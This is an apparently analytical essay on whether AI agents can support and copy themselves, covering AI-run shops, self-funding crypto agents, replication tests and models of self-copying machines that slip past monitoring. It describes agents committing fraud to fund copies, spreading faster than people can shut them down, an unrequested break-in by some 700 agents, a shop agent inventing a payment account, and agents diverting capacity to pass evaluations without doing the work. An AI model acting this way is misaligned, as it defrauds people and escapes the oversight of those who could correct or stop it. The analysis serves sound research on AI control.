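Two traders who spend everything on each other each end up with half the money. If one bought only from itself while the other kept buying from it, it would end up with all the money. Trading is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar a trader spends on the other brings it at least twice the benefit of a dollar it spends on itself. In a market with two powerful AI agents and two people, where every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person, the AI agents and the people never trade with each other in equilibrium. The AI agents buy only from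 themselves and each other, so they contribute nothing to people.

This looks like the separate machine economy in Alexander's story, but it depends on people being unable to lower their prices. In the model, each seller provides a fixed benefit per dollar. A real translator who finds no work at $30 an hour could charge $3 instead, which would give the buyer ten times as much for each dollar. The model also has no scarce land, so the people in it lose nothing when the AI agents ignore them.

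Whether firms with no human workers can outcompete the others depends partly on how well AI agents work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence at tasks from coordination, which determines how well a firm performs as it grows. In their illustrative example, if c is the average coordination of a firm's members, the most productive size for the firm is

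1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

This gives a best size of 6 members when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When c is 1 or more, size has no limit, and a single giant AI firm can take over any market with enough demand. Greater competence raises each member's output without changing the best size.

The change can be sudden. In one version of the example, all twelve human specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and the specialists' employment falls to zero. In another version, where people will accept lower wages, specialists keep their jobs in a small market even when AI is better than they are at everything. This contradicts the complete separation that Cai and colleagues found, because wages can fall in this version.

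Imas and colleagues think today's agents still coordinate poorly. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks, and report that in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. But in July 2026 about 700 agents coordinated a break-in at the software company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. An AI-only firm in this model rents its computing at a fixed price, so it could take over a market and still depend on the people who make chips.

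### The distance to closed production

Chips are probably the most difficult input to replace. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced ones. These factories print the circuits with lithography machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines. Each machine has roughly 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries, and those suppliers need equipment and materials of their own. Each of these products would need a row and a column in the input table. If people stopped working tomorrow, the existing chips could keep running as long as they had power and cooling, but no new chips would be made to replace them.

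Energy is somewhat easier to supply without people. A solar farm needs no fuel and can produce power for decades, though somebody has to replace failed electronics and damaged cables. A gas power station also needs wells and pipelines to supply its fuel. Maintenance may be harder to automate than production, because a production line repeats the same movements in a place designed for them, while every burst pipe in an old building is a little different. Machines may eventually be able to do each of these jobs, but closed production requires them to do all of them at the same time.

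Legal title is a different kind of obstacle, because courts do not generally recognise AI systems as owners. Land, machines and bank accounts therefore belong to people, governments or organisations such as companies. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing would still be renting it from one of these owners. Ownership matters because whoever holds the scarce resources can receive the income even when nobody works, as Korinek's first condition and the rent in the energy example both show.

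Owners don't always control what they own. Korinek sees large technology companies as forerunners of the machines in his model, because they absorb ever more resources to improve themselves while their shareholders have little control. When companies own one another's shares in a chain, the human owners can have even less control over decisions.

There is also some early evidence about how AI agents behave when they run more than a single market. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and pay wages. The simulation tracked every rupee. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many:

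| | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Businesses that sold anything | 304 | 458 |
| Revenue per active business, in rupees | 953 | 2,922 |
| Wages paid, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue rose 4.6-fold, but the small differences in wages and price changes could easily be due to chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the businesses kept the difference. Every active process breaks even in Kantorovich's optimal plan, so this economy was far from optimal. The agents could have changed prices at any time, but did so only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run.

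Money given directly to the agents didn't circulate much either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, which still had 96.7% of it 13 days later. They estimate that the agents spent 3–4% of the gift, compared with 20–50% for human households. Agents that hoard money would buy little from one another. An economy that relied on their purchases would need them to absorb resources the way Korinek's machines do.

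The comparison with people is a little unfair, since studies of human households usually follow them for months, and real restaurants rarely rewrite their menus within two weeks. The simulation was also designed to make menus slow to change. Replacing the agents' Qwen model, made by Alibaba, with one from OpenAI changed every outcome the researchers compared, so other agents might well have responded to the tourists differently. Reminding the business owners that they could raise wages might also have been enough, but the researchers did not test this.

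## AI agents that pay for their own running costs

A single AI agent could support itself by earning enough to rent its computing, and could then go on working after its developer had lost interest or died. This is a much narrower kind of self-sufficiency than an economy without people would need, since that economy would have to make its own chips and power stations. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-sovereign if it pays its own costs, keeps itself running and adapts to change without continuing human involvement. They consider such agents possible in the near term but accept that none exists yet.

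### Breaking even and spreading

An agent breaks even if its expected income over some period at least equals its costs. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C

where R is revenue and C is the combined cost of running the model, outside tools, rented servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Failed attempts can matter more than all the rest. If an agent spends $10 on computing for each job and satisfies one client in forty, it has to charge more than $400 for each success. One in forty, or 2.5%, is the success rate that Qu and colleagues cite for a leading agent on freelance projects in 2025, though agents have improved since then.

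Spreading is harder than breaking even, because every agent eventually runs out of money or gets shut down. The number of agents grows only if each one, on average, pays for more than one successor before that happens.

Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and spends $20 of it on computing. Starting a copy costs $200, so the agent has to save for 20 days. Each day there is a 2% chance that somebody shuts it down. Out of 100 such agents, about 67 are still running after 20 days. Each of them starts a copy, which brings the total to about 134. If nothing else changed, there would be about 18,000 agents after 360 days.

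The number grows because more than half of the agents survive long enough to afford a copy. With other figures, the same agents can die out:

| Daily income | Daily chance of shutdown | Days to save for a copy | Agents that survive that long | Average copies per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2% | 20 | 67% | 2.0 |
| $30 | 5% | 20 | 36% | 0.6 |
| $25 | 2% | 40 | 45% | 0.8 |
| $21 | 2% | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
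| $21 | 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 4.5 |

All of these agents earn more than their computing costs, but in three of the five cases their numbers shrink. A profit of $1 a day is enough for them to spread if hardly anybody shuts them down. According to Qu and colleagues, agents have to start copies faster than people can remove them in order to spread.

The example assumes that every copy finds as much work as the original did. This could hold for the first few hundred agents, but 18,000 agents that all designed logos would not each earn $30 a day.

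### Competition from agents with owners

The copies would also have to compete with agents that belong to companies. If $20 of computing reliably earns $30, a company can borrow money and start a thousand agents doing the same work at once, without saving for 20 days to start each one. Other companies would follow, and the price of the work would fall towards the cost of the computing. If income fell to $20.50 a day, an agent without an owner would need 400 days to save for a copy. With a 2% daily chance of shutdown, about 3 agents in 10,000 would last that long.

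Any trade easy enough for an ownerless agent to cover its running costs is likely to attract many competitors. Companies in that trade also have bank accounts, regular customers, enforceable contracts and sometimes discounts on computing. An ownerless agent needs an advantage to offset these, such as lower costs or a disregard for the law.

An ownerless agent has one small saving because it has no owner to pay. A company wants some profit and will stop expanding when there is hardly any left, whereas an ownerless agent can keep running as long as it covers its costs. But an agent that only covers its costs can't afford to make a copy of itself, so shutdowns would gradually reduce the number of such agents.

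Qu and colleagues answer a similar doubt by pointing out that an agent needn't be profitable at everything, or all the time. It could cover its costs with a few narrow tasks, perhaps ones too small to interest a company. This is a reasonable argument that some self-supporting agents could exist, but tasks that small would not support many.

A better reply is that agents could turn to crime. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent seeking revenue could find that fraud or other illegal work pays much more than honest work, even if its developer didn't intend this. Law-abiding companies don't compete for this work, so they don't push its profits down. If fraud brought in $60 a day, the agent in the example could afford a copy after five days. To stop such agents from spreading, people would have to shut down about 13% of them each day, compared with 3.4% for agents that earn $30 a day.

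However, criminals can also run agents, and these would compete for the same victims. Victims, banks and the police also have more reason to pursue an agent that commits fraud than one that designs logos. The argument about competition therefore doesn't rule out self-supporting agents, but it suggests that a large share of those that spread would be breaking the law.

### Shops run by Claude

In the best-documented attempts to make an agent cover its own costs, the agent runs a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one that Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly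 fee.

The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

For the second phase, the companies switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better search tools and a system for keeping customer records. They also made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which was among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

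The companies also added a second agent as chief executive to make Claudius stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite the new agent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this second phase, does not say whether the profits are calculated after subtracting the cost of running Claude, the cost that matters most for breaking even. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals. For example, both agents were ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to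 Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees, and that the lease cost $7,500 a month. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. Sales had brought in about $20,000, roughly what the AI alone had cost.

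Those sales come to roughly $130 a day. Bloomberg reported in the spring that Luna had calculated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The shop's finances may be even worse than this comparison suggests. Five months' rent and the AI bill total $57,500, while the budget and sales together could have covered only about $60,000 of spending. This leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills separately.

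A shop in an expensive district is a hard test, and Andon Labs opened it to study AI managers rather than to make a profit. An agent that sold only digital services would pay no rent. But Luna would have lost money even rent-free, because sales only just covered the AI bill and left almost nothing to pay for the goods.

### Agents with their own digital money

In 2026, Conway Research published Automaton, an open-source attempt to build agents that run entirely online and pay for themselves. Each agent pays for its computing from its own cryptocurrency wallet, and Conway Research's slogan for the project is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent can also change its own code and, if it earns enough, start "child" agents.

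Conway Research claims to have built the first AI that can earn its own existence. COAI Research's critical analysis, *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, confirms that the project has working code but gives no earnings figures for any of its agents. The code shows that developers can make an agent's survival depend on its income, which is much easier than getting the agent to earn enough to cover its costs. One profitable agent would not settle whether agents can support themselves, because those that ran out of money would have disappeared. A fair test would need the accounts of every agent launched.

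COAI Research thinks the current agents probably can't do serious harm, and is more worried about their incentives. Automaton gives every agent three written rules, the first of which forbids causing harm. But an agent has the most to gain from interpreting the rules loosely when it is about to run out of money, and nobody outside the system enforces them.

Other evidence that agents earn income is weak. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Chinese developer MiniMax says one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some set-ups. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, so the blogging agent could have broken even. This is far from proof, because it combines one developer's account of a single week with MiniMax's advertised costs.

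According to Qu and colleagues, most agents that hold their own cryptocurrency have a single source of income, usually a meme coin. A meme coin's value depends on the popularity of a joke, so this income can vanish as soon as buyers lose interest. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts agents that use blockchains into categories, and the category for agents that would fund their own operations is one of the emptiest.

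*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a review by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a network of mostly academic researchers. It argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments but does not make the agent autonomous. The agent can pay without a person approving each payment, which ordinary payment companies can also offer. A wallet does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to switch off, because its operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

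The review treats agents that nobody can shut down as a serious future danger. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has caused harm, so Allen and colleagues recommend built-in spending limits and automatic suspensions for unusual behaviour. They leave open how people could reliably detect and stop a harmful agent on a system that no single organisation runs.

### Starting copies without human help

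To spread, an agent would have to set up each copy by itself as well as pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills this setup requires, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. In results published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five models tested. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

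Later that year the institute reported that success rates in its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Allen and colleagues likewise report that models completed many of the separate tasks but not the whole process, and that identity checks were a particular obstacle.

Success rates on separate tasks can overstate how often an agent would complete a whole copy. If a copy requires five independent steps and an agent succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all five in only about 8% of attempts. An agent that can afford to keep trying may still succeed eventually, but each failed attempt adds to the cost of a copy. The institute's published figures predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they may understate what agents can do now.

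### The three tests today

Self-supporting agents do not yet pass the test of persistence, because no verified population of them exists to keep competing. Project Vend and Luna's shop each depend on a company that can end the experiment at any time. If agents did meet the condition for spreading, they would easily pass the persistence test.

AI agents that pay for their own running costs are self-supporting only in the way that a freelance translator is. They fall far short of meeting the test of closed production because people provide their computing and most of their income, and would still do so if the agents made higher profits.

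People also still have control. An agent that rents its model and servers depends on companies that can refuse to serve it, and a company that closes its account loses only one small customer. Thousands of agents spread over many companies and countries would be much harder to deal with, but people would not have to catch every one. The number of agents would fall if people shut down more than half of them before each could afford a copy of itself.

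## A model in which self-copying machines displace consumption

An AI agent that has to earn the money it runs on spreads only if it can afford a copy before somebody shuts it down. The software in a firm's machines could spread more easily, because the firm pays for the electricity and wants the machines to run. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which this software also decides how many new machines to build. Unless buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, software that builds slightly too many copies of its machine will spread. In the model's only stable outcome, machines build more machines and make nothing for people.

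Korinek showed that a machines-only economy could exist, and Ely and Szentes ask whether competition would lead to one. In their model, machines work for people and never compete with them directly, whereas *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes AI systems that could outcompete people.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed an early draft in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The 25 January 2024 version contains three theorems. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a later version dated 10 December 2025. LSE Research Online's *Szentes, Balázs*, a publication list generated in March 2026, includes no journal version.

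### Machines that make machines

The economy uses hardware and electricity to produce consumption goods for people and more hardware. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so the machines have to replace themselves before anything is left for people. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people own both the electricity and the firms.

Each firm runs one machine and tries to maximize its profit by deciding how much electricity the machine gets and whether to unplug it. The software decides what the machine makes. Software with setting h first builds h copies of its machine, each with the same software, and then uses any remaining output for consumption goods. Ely and Szentes regard human control of the machines' power as a best case for people.

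They give no numerical example, but a simple one is easy to construct. Suppose a machine that gets e units of electricity produces

f(e) = 4e/(1 + e)

units of output, and that there is one unit of electricity to share among all the machines. A "unit" of machines could be a million actual machines.

| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
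|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People consume the most when there is one unit of machines, which is the efficient state. With three units, the electricity is divided among so many machines that each can only just replace itself.

The function is only an illustration and doesn't meet all the paper's technical conditions. For instance, the paper assumes that the first tiny amount of hardware adds output at an infinite rate, but in the example the rate is 4. No function could meet both this assumption and the paper's cap on the output of a single machine, though the proofs don't seem to need the infinite rate.

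### Evolutionary stability

Ely and Szentes study competitive equilibria, in which prices balance supply and demand in every market and new firms enter until profits are zero. In the efficient state of the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity, then earns 2 by selling one copy of the machine and one unit of consumption goods.

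They then ask what happens if an error changes the software in a few machines. A population is evolutionarily stable if a small number of variants cannot spread in it. The idea comes from biology, where a mutation spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than others. A machine's offspring are its copies, and ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so a variant spreads if it averages more than one working copy per generation.

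The paper counts an equilibrium as stable if no variant can more than replace itself. A variant that exactly replaces itself can therefore survive indefinitely in a stable equilibrium. Biologists' usual definition is stricter and requires variants to die out.

### Transparent machines

If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine has, different machines can sell at different prices. Every equilibrium is then efficient, as economists would expect of a competitive market. At least some of these equilibria are also evolutionarily stable (Theorem 1).

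Suppose a variant uses one unit of electricity to make 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumption goods. If nobody will pay anything for the copies, its owner earns 0.9 and pays 1 for electricity. The owner does better to unplug the machine, so the variant disappears.

But transparency without the low price would not stop the variant from spreading. If every machine sold for 1, the variant's owner would earn 0.9 from consumption goods and 1.1 from copies. This covers the 2 that the machine and its electricity cost, so the owner could keep running it and the variant would spread. Both sets of prices are consistent with an efficient equilibrium, because nobody has yet traded the variant. Theorem 1 therefore shows that prices can keep variants from spreading, but not that a market will reach the right prices before the variants appear.

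### Opaque machines

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. There are then two kinds of equilibrium: the efficient one, and one in which machines make only machines. Only the second kind is stable (Theorem 2).

In the efficient state, the variant that builds 1.1 copies gets one unit of electricity like any other machine, so its numbers grow by 10% a generation. If there were initially one variant for every thousand ordinary machines, there would be about ten per thousand after 24 generations and nearly a hundred per thousand after 48. People could unplug any machine, but they wouldn't know which ones to unplug.

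No variant can spread in the machines-only state. Suppose somebody adds a few ordinary machines that would each make one copy and then work for people. Like the rest, each gets a third of a unit of electricity, which is enough for exactly one copy, so they survive but never produce anything for people.

In this state, machines and electricity cost nothing, even though people have nothing to consume. Anyone who could build a machine and be sure of its software could run it on the free electricity and sell people consumption goods. The model excludes this because nobody can be sure of any machine's software. In a real economy, the reward for verifying a machine's software would grow as consumption fell.

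The theorem also doesn't describe how the economy gets from one state to the other. Ely and Szentes note that their analysis would be much the same if firms could scrap surplus machines for free. In the example, if every machine builds h copies and firms scrap the ones they don't need, people consume (2 − √h)², a formula that is not in the paper.

| Copies built by each machine | Consumption |
|---|---|
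| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.07 |

A single variant that builds 1.1 copies and takes over completely would therefore reduce people's consumption by about a tenth. The catastrophe requires a long series of variants, each building more copies than the last. People would probably notice the early losses. But if the first variant had already replaced every ordinary machine, they would need an old copy of the software to restore the ordinary ones.

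### Imperfect monitoring

Real buyers have partial information about a machine. In the paper's third case, buyers see how many copies the seller's machine made, plus or minus an error of at most a. Theorem 3 states that however small a is, the machines-only equilibrium is still the only stable one.

Surprisingly, very good monitoring works much less well than perfect monitoring. This is because slight variants are hard to detect, and as a variant gets slighter, its chance of detection shrinks faster than its advantage does.

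Suppose the error is at most 0.2. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings range from 0.8 to 1.2. Buyers treat any machine with a reading in that range as ordinary, and a reading above 1.2 exposes a variant. To be as hard on the variants as possible, Ely and Szentes assume that buyers then destroy all the copies that the exposed machine made. A variant with the setting h therefore leaves at least

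h × G(1 + a − h)

working copies on average, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x.

The size of this bound depends on how common large errors are. Suppose the errors have a triangular distribution, so that small ones are the most common and the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at −0.2 and 0.2. The following figures are not from the paper:

| Copies built | Chance of exposure | Working copies left, at least |
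|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.1% | 1.009 |
| 1.05 | 3.1% | 1.017 |
| 1.10 | 12.5% | 0.963 |
| 1.20 | 50% | 0.600 |

The variant that builds 1.05 copies avoids exposure with probability 0.969, so it spreads, because 1.05 × 0.969 is 1.017, which is above 1. For the variant that builds 1.1 copies, the bound is below 1 and doesn't establish that the variant spreads. It could still spread if buyers kept some of the suspicious machines.

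Doubling the number of extra copies from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the variant's advantage but quadruples its chance of exposure. The same is true in reverse, so a small enough variant always comes out ahead. The general proof uses calculus. The rate at which the bound changes with h is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

where g is the density of the errors. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches 1, because no error is larger than a. The second term approaches zero, because errors close to the maximum are extremely rare. The bound is exactly 1 for an ordinary machine and rises from there, so some slight variant must exceed it.

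### How fast the variants spread

Good monitoring has a large effect on how fast variants spread, though it may seem useless given the theorem. The next table uses triangular errors again and assumes that buyers destroy all copies of every exposed machine. Each row shows the variant that spreads fastest.

| Largest error | Copies built by the fastest variant | Growth per generation | Generations to multiply a hundredfold |
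|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.038 | 1.9% | about 240 |
| 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.5% | about 930 |
| 0.02 | 1.0004 | 0.02% | about 23,000 |

Monitoring that is ten times as precise slows the spread almost a hundredfold, from 240 generations to 23,000. That means going from 20 years to about 1,900 if a generation lasts a month, and from ten days to a little over two and a half years if it lasts an hour. Whether imperfect monitoring protects people in practice therefore depends on how quickly the machines copy themselves, which is not part of the theorem.

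### The shape of the errors

The proof works only if the density of the errors falls continuously to zero at the edge of their range. Suppose instead that every error between −0.2 and 0.2 is equally likely. A variant that builds 1.05 copies then has a 12.5% chance of exposure and leaves only 0.92 working copies on average if buyers destroy the rest. Smaller variants also fail to spread under this treatment, because halving the extra copies only halves the chance of exposure. With uniformly distributed errors, the proof fails whenever the largest error is 0.5 or less.

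However, this is probably the least troubling of the paper's assumptions. Measurement errors often result from many small disturbances that partly cancel out, which makes the largest errors rare.

The buyers' behaviour is harder to accept. They assume that every machine is ordinary until a reading proves otherwise. In the triangular example, an ordinary machine gives a reading above 1.19 about one time in 800, while a variant that builds 1.05 copies does so about one time in 22. A buyer who thought variants were at all common would want a discount on a machine with a reading that high, but buyers in the model pay the full price. If errors can be any size, as with a bell curve, no reading can prove that a machine is a variant, so every variant passes as ordinary.

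Buyers also have little personal reason to be more suspicious. If copies sell for 1, the variant earns its owner 0.95 from consumption goods and 1.05 from copies, the same total as an ordinary machine. The harm is an externality because it comes from the surplus of machines that builds up across the economy.

### A regulator with a fixed limit

The model has no regulator, and adding one changes the result. Suppose a regulator orders firms to scrap the copies of any machine with a reading above about 1.18, even though an ordinary machine can produce such a reading by chance. With the triangular errors, selection then favours machines that build about 1.02 copies. Machines that build more lose too many copies to the regulator, and those that build fewer don't replace themselves. Firms scrap about 2% of copies, and people consume about 98% of what they would in the efficient state. These figures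 are again calculated from the example and are not results in the paper.

The limit has to stay fixed. If the regulator keeps raising it to match the readings of the machines in use, each slight variant becomes normal and the next one can spread. Similar drift could occur without a regulator if buyers judge machines by comparing them with others on the market.

A limit also works only if the readings are accurate. Firms might use AI to inspect machines, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI auditor can miss the same faults as the system it checks. The paper argues that markets will drift towards high measured activity with little human control unless they have shared ways to verify AI's work and properly priced liability for harm. Liability would address the externality in Ely and Szentes's model by giving each firm a reason to care whether its machine is a variant.

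### Records and family trees

In the model, the buyer of a machine sees only the reading from the machine that built it. A buyer who also had the readings from the builder's ancestors could learn much more, because errors tend to cancel out over many readings.

When readings have triangularly distributed errors of up to 0.2, the average over 25 generations of ordinary machines is usually within 0.02 of 1. A line of variants that each build 1.05 copies would average about 1.05, which is two and a half times as far from 1 and strong grounds for suspicion. By then, the number of these variants would have grown by only about half.

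A variant with a smaller advantage can spread before it can be detected from such records. One that builds an average of 1.001 copies would multiply a hundredfold in about 4,700 generations, and even then the average along a single line of descent would not reliably distinguish it from an ordinary machine. Combining the readings from all its relatives would help a great deal, but someone would have to record which machine built which.

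### Software that installs itself

The model also assumes that a machine always puts its own software on the hardware it builds, and that people can't change the software. Today people usually decide what software goes on a new machine. If they install it from an approved original, a fault in one machine isn't copied to the machines it builds. If they could also reinstall the original on existing hardware, they could undo a takeover in a single round.

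People also don't need to understand software to notice that it has changed. A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and almost any alteration to the file changes it. A firm could use one to confirm that a program matched the approved version, even if it couldn't predict what the program would do. This check would stop most variants that arise from copying errors, the kind Ely and Szentes describe.

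Ely and Szentes interpret their model literally as robots that build robots, and more loosely as AI used to train new AI. In the second case, comparing a new system with an approved original would not help, because each generation is meant to differ from the last. If the older system can influence the training, it might pass on a tendency that nobody intended. The model is therefore more worrying when applied to AI development than to factories, although its precise results about h are harder to apply to AI.

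### Rewards and prices

Marginal Revolution suggests relaxing the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. Rising costs would then make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. The model already includes some of this effect because the supply of electricity is fixed. In the example, output per machine falls from 2 to 1 as the stock of machines triples. Growth then stops, but only when nothing is left for people.

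The post also suggests better contracts between people and machines, but these can't help in the model as it stands, because the software follows a fixed rule and doesn't seek rewards. A further question in the post is what would happen if variants multiplied at the expense of other machines instead of people.

Pinter studies AI agents that do respond to rewards. Each firm in this model gives an agent some computing capacity A, and the agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. The agent chooses b to maximize

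m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after possible disasters, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task.

If agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin, so an agent that cares partly about profit has a reason to divert less. But more diversion across the economy also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. The higher risk lowers m, which makes useful work less attractive to the agent but doesn't change its reward for the unauthorised task. These two effects can produce a good equilibrium with little diversion and a bad one with a lot.

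To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1–1.3% chance of a disaster. This is weak evidence because the values are guesses by AI systems and, as Pinter acknowledges, the low diversion is largely an input to the calculation.

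Pinter's agents respond to prices because profit is one of their fixed aims. In Ely and Szentes's model, the software has no aim that would make it respond to prices, and selection can change it. If agents that cared less about profit made more copies of themselves, selection could gradually remove the motive that Pinter's result relies on.

### Selection that favours helpful machines

Variants can also lose if they depend on others that refuse to help them. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might treat people kindly because their own existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) builds on his idea with a model in which selection can favour AI that benefits people. In one version, people contribute only by restoring AI systems. Unless people direct this help to aligned AI accurately enough, selection favours no alignment at all, even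 when AI cannot restore itself. This minimum accuracy is still less demanding than the perfect transparency that Ely and Szentes's theorem requires.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes no human control and asks whether AI agents could police one another. Half of the agents grow hops and half grow barley, and they have to trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to send to people and how much to use to expand its farm. Selfish agents expand faster, so agents that share with people but trade with everyone alike lose out to them.

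Agents could also refuse to trade with those that don't share. This rule is still not evolutionarily stable in Chassang's analysis. One weakness is that while everyone shares, an agent that never checks its partners does just as well as one that does, so checking can die out before any selfish agents arrive. A stricter rule also excludes agents that fail to exclude others. It can withstand a few variants, but not a steady supply of them in a limited population.

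Suppose, for example, that strict agents send half their beer to people and trade only with one another, while selfish agents keep everything. If a share x of the agents are strict, a strict agent finds a willing partner with probability x, so it has x/2 left for expansion on average, compared with 1 − x for a selfish agent. The strict agents therefore expand faster only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population, and a run of bad luck that takes them below that level can eliminate them.

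Under the rule that lasts longest in Chassang's analysis, followers share with people and exclude other agents only while followers are a large majority. The rule survives because its followers stop making sacrifices when they become dangerous, but this also means that people would lose their share whenever selfish agents became common. All these forms of policing require agents to see one another's principles before they trade. Chassang treats this visibility as a design choice, whereas Ely and Szentes consider perfect transparency unrealistic.

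## Whether AI agents evolve under market pressure

Ely and Szentes assumed that machines copy their own software and that some copies differ from the original. Today's AI agents rarely copy themselves, but they differ from one another, and people copy the ones that do well. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this is enough for harmful traits to spread through a market.

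### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

- variation: its members differ
- inheritance: later members resemble the earlier ones they came from
- unequal reproduction: some kinds of member leave more successors than others

The conditions don't mention genes or living things. In a market for AI agents, at least four things could meet them:

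| What could evolve | How it varies | How successors inherit it | Why some kinds spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Developers train different models | Someone adapts an existing model or trains a new one on its output | People copy some models more than others |
| Prompts, here an agent's standing instructions | Owners write different ones | Someone copies a prompt and edits it | Owners keep the prompts that make money |
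| Products | Companies sell different agents | A new version builds on the last one or imitates a rival | Customers prefer some products |
| Purchasing choices | Firms choose their agents by different rules | Managers copy successful firms | Firms that choose well grow faster |

Inheritance doesn't require exact copies. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) counts modification and imitation as well as copying. But evolution does require some inheritance, so when one agent takes market share from another, that isn't evolution if later agents inherit nothing from the winner.

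The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, separates two causes of change. If z is some trait of an agent and w is the number of successors it leaves, the average of z changes from one generation to the next by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors and Δz is the difference between an agent and its successors. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes that happen during copying.

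For example, suppose half the agents in a market write 200 tokens per task and half write 400. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.) The brief agents leave 1.2 successors each on average and the wordy ones 0.8. If the copies are exact, the average falls from 300 tokens to 280. If every copy writes 30 tokens more than its parent, the average rises to 310. The market favours short answers in both cases, but somebody who saw only the rise might conclude that it favoured long ones.

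### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition will weaken developers' control over which agents spread, so that natural selection may become a dominant force.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
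4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism among animals and people will not make AI agents altruistic towards people.

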